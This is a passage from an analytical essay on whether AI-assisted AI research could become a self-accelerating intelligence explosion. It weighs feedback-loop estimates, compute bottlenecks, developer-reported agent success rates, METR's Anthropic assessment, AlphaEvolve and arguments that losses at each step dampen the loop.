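*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates from existing data, in what it calls a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that the loops are too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. The futurist Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That puts it at roughly a tenth to a fifth of the strength needed, so feedback would turn a 10% improvement into one of about 11% to 12.5%.

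These estimates are compatible with an r of 1.2, because r describes a world in which AI does all the research. Today the strength of the loop also depends on how much of the research AI does and how useful its help is. If AI took over more of the research, the loop could get several times stronger without any change in r.

The economists also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones. An AI system might get better at AI research benchmarks without getting better at other valuable work. Self-edited scaffolds are especially prone to this problem, because a benchmark score usually determines which edits are kept. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026) in a personal capacity, say that the main reason to study recursive self-improvement is to forecast how capable AI will become. A gain limited to the benchmark does little to inform that forecast.

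### The hardware bottleneck

AI research needs chips for experiments as well as people or agents to plan them. Suppose research output is proportional to

labour^0.6 × compute^0.4

and compute is fixed. Doubling the labour then raises output only 1.52 times, since 2^0.6 ≈ 1.52. If r is 1.4, a doubling of labour now brings 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84 doublings of software. That is below 1, so progress slows. With this split, r would have to exceed 1.67 for progress to speed up.

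The bottleneck is tighter still if labour is a poor substitute for compute. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1, research on the same chips has a maximum speed, however much labour is added. In a standard model that gives the two inputs equal weight, the maximum is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times the starting speed. With σ = 0.5, unlimited labour would only double the speed of research. With σ = 0.75 the limit is 8 times, and with σ = 0.9 it is 512 times. Of these three limits, only the first would stop an explosion almost at once.

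Attempts to measure σ have been inconclusive. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data from four AI companies for 2014 to 2024. A basic version of its model gave a σ of about 2.6, which would mean that labour replaces compute easily. A version that accounted for the growing size of leading AI models gave a σ of about zero, which would mean that labour can hardly replace compute at all. The dataset is too small to show which estimate is right.

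People who expect an explosion reply that better software also lets the same chips run more experiments. For example, a training method that halves the computation an experiment needs allows twice as many experiments. If each doubling of software cuts the computation the average experiment needs by a factor of 1.41, the effective r in the earlier example rises from 0.84 to 1.4 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 1.12, which is above the threshold again.

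Good researchers also need fewer experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 saved compute in Sherburn's TasteVal tests, which is direct evidence that skill can replace compute, at least when someone has already chosen the problem.

These savings shrink if experiments have to be large. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses an analysis of the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to Transformers, the kind behind today's language models. In training runs of 10^15 operations, switching helped about as much as using 6 times the computation. The equivalent figure was 28 times at 10^17 operations and an estimated 91 times at the scale developers were using in 2017. Someone who tested Transformers only in small runs would have greatly underestimated their benefit, and much of that benefit would never have appeared if computing power had stopped growing. Past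 rates of software progress may therefore overstate how fast software could improve on a fixed stock of chips.

Events at OpenAI in August suggest that research compute is scarce. New security rules cut the chips allocated to reinforcement learning experiments on its Astra model by a further 59% in a week, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, so agents would help there by choosing better experiments, but not much by thinking of more.

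### What OpenAI reports

OpenAI published newer figures on November 18 in a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

Doubling the success rate can more than double the time saved. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the attempt fails, the person does the whole task. At a 23% success rate, the average time is 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 ≈ 2.8 hours, barely less than the three hours of working alone. At 46%, it is 2.1 hours, about 1.4 times as fast as working alone.

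Success varied widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those for writing code to run finished models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. The rise in success rates overstates the agents' progress if researchers learned to hand over only suitable tasks, and understates it if they began handing over harder ones.

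Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data to argue that benchmarks make agents look far more capable than they are in real research. He estimates from benchmark trends that the best agents in September should have completed 80% of tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. In OpenAI's own work, he estimates that they reached 80% only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. Part of the gap may come from vague or impossible requests, an objection Naam discusses. But real requests are often vague, and a scaffold that works well only on clearly specified tasks will help researchers less than its benchmark score suggests.

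OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its compute. In the same kind of model as before, with output proportional to labour^a × compute^(1−a), losing either should reduce output by the same amount:

0.6^a = 0.7^(1−a)

This gives a labour exponent of a ≈ 0.41, and each loss would cut output by about 19%. The agents would therefore make research about 1.23 times as fast. This estimate is rough, because the question was hypothetical and the two medians may come from different people. But it is consistent with agents replacing a lot of labour while compute limits the overall gain. With this exponent, r would have to exceed 2.4 for progress to accelerate, assuming experiments don't come to need less compute.

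### What Anthropic's figures show

Estimates for Anthropic are higher. The company gave METR access to internal data, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that progress there had roughly doubled in speed. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that, by METR's estimate, Anthropic's benchmark scores rose in one year by as much as they would previously have risen in two, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

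If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 0.8 of that increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, so AI would have made development about 1.7 times as fast. METR said the estimate was substantially uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

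Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of many benchmarks began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models arrived and developers began to focus more on reinforcement learning. Agents could then do little research without close supervision. A doubling of speed is therefore not by itself a sign of recursion, and the case for recursion at Anthropic depends on how well METR could separate the effect of AI's help from that of new techniques.

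In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December, Anthropic's chief science officer shares a different measure, the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed more than growing compute to recent capability gains. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, fewer than outsiders had typically estimated.

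This supports one part of the explosion argument, that software can improve a great deal without ever-larger training runs. It doesn't show how much compute the experiments behind those improvements needed. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Pretraining loss also doesn't measure the effects of later training, including reinforcement learning. A new scaffold would not change an existing model's pretraining loss. If better scaffolds led researchers to better training methods, the effect would appear only in the loss of later models, mixed with the effects of other changes.

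### Scaffolds or models?

OpenAI's success rate doubled between March and October, but both its models and its scaffolds improved over those months. OpenAI attributed the rise in researchers' spending on agents to greater use, more expensive models, changes to scaffolds and changes in the models' behaviour, but did not say how much each contributed.

OpenAI could separate the effects of the model and the scaffold by running its March and October models in both the March and October scaffolds, on the same tasks. If the March model solved 23% of tasks in the March scaffold and 27% in the October scaffold, and the October model solved 40% and 46%, the model would account for most of the gain, and the scaffold would add 4 to 6 points.

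Earlier comparisons suggest roughly this result for short, well-defined work. In the tests by Dan and colleagues, the choice of model explained about nine times as much of the variation in success as the choice of scaffold. Scaffolds mattered more on long tasks, and research tasks are often long. The effects of model and scaffold are also hard to separate completely, because developers increasingly train models to work inside particular scaffolds.

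Even a large contribution from scaffolds would not show that AI had designed them. OpenAI's engineers may have written the most useful changes by hand. To support the argument for self-improving scaffolds, a company would have to measure the research speedup from only the changes that agents proposed.

### Agents that improved AI development directly

A few results avoid this problem because an agent's work was used directly in AI development. The clearest comes from AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in a 2025 paper of the same name. AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of programs, and Gemini, Google's own model, proposes changes to them. An automatic test scores the results, and the best programs become the starting points for more changes.

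AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also made a kernel used to train Gemini 23% faster, cutting the model's total training time by 1%.

AlphaEvolve made the kernel run 1.23 times as fast, which cut the kernel's own running time by about 19%. Total training time fell by only 1%, so the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of it. Even if AlphaEvolve had sped up every part of training by the same amount, total training time would have fallen by only about 19%.

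This loop is real but weak. Gemini helped make the training of later Gemini models cheaper, but Novikov and colleagues describe the gains as moderate and write that each turn of the loop takes months. If a 1% saving let Google train a model that was, say, 0.5% better at finding such savings, the next saving would be 1.005%. AlphaEvolve's work on data centres is still useful evidence about the hardware bottleneck, because it turned software research into extra compute.

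Gemini has improved a great deal since 2025, so a current version of the system might find larger savings. But it would start from code that an agent had already improved.

Recursive, Clune's company, applies its system to AI research and reports improving on a benchmark solution from a large public project. Improving on such a solution is harder than repairing a weak starting scaffold. But unlike AlphaEvolve's kernel, a benchmark solution doesn't help a developer until someone uses it in a real training run, and some methods that help in small experiments stop helping at larger scales. Karpathy's autoresearch experiment partly checked for this by testing the agent's changes in longer training.

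### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that coding agents are speeding up AI development, and he expects a year or more of rapid progress at the leading companies. But in *Lossy self-improvement*, he doubts that this amounts to a runaway loop. He argues that although models are getting better and helping to build their successors, friction in the process means only part of each improvement feeds into the next.

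Several such losses appear in the developers' figures. Agents working alone fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. People have to check the agents' results. Extra experiments have to wait for chips, and faster kernels speed up only the part of training that uses them. Agents working in parallel may also repeat one another's ideas.

Small losses at successive steps multiply, which can make gains shrink from one round of improvement to the next. Suppose that without friction, each round would be 1.5 times as large as the last, and that a gain has to pass through five steps to reach the next round. If each step preserves 90% of the gain, only 59% gets through (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). Each round is then about 0.89 times as large as the last (1.5 × 0.59 ≈ 0.89).

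The best reply is that a modest reduction in losses would turn a fading loop into an accelerating one. In the same calculation, if each step preserved 95% instead of 90%, 77% of the gain would get through, and each round would be 1.16 times as large as the last. The case against acceleration therefore depends on losses staying large enough to keep each round smaller than the last, even though companies use agents partly to reduce them. OpenAI says its agents have become so good at troubleshooting research infrastructure that one team stopped holding help sessions for researchers.

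In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, the blogger invertedpassion (2026) argues that reinforcement learning already involves a crude form of recursion. Companies train models in simulated workplaces, each with its own documents, tasks and criteria for success. Human experts design these simulations, but agents can now help, for example by interviewing the expert. A model trained this way could help build better simulations for its successor. The blogger also warns that Anthropic had a reason to emphasise acceleration, because it was about to sell shares to the public.

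Lambert's objection is hardest to answer where the loss comes from outside the agents' control. Better scaffolds can reduce failed attempts and wasted experiments, but they cannot make a chip factory deliver sooner. A training run that needs two months of computing will still take two months unless the agents find a way to train with less computing. As agents remove other delays, waiting for chips and training runs will take up a growing share of each round.
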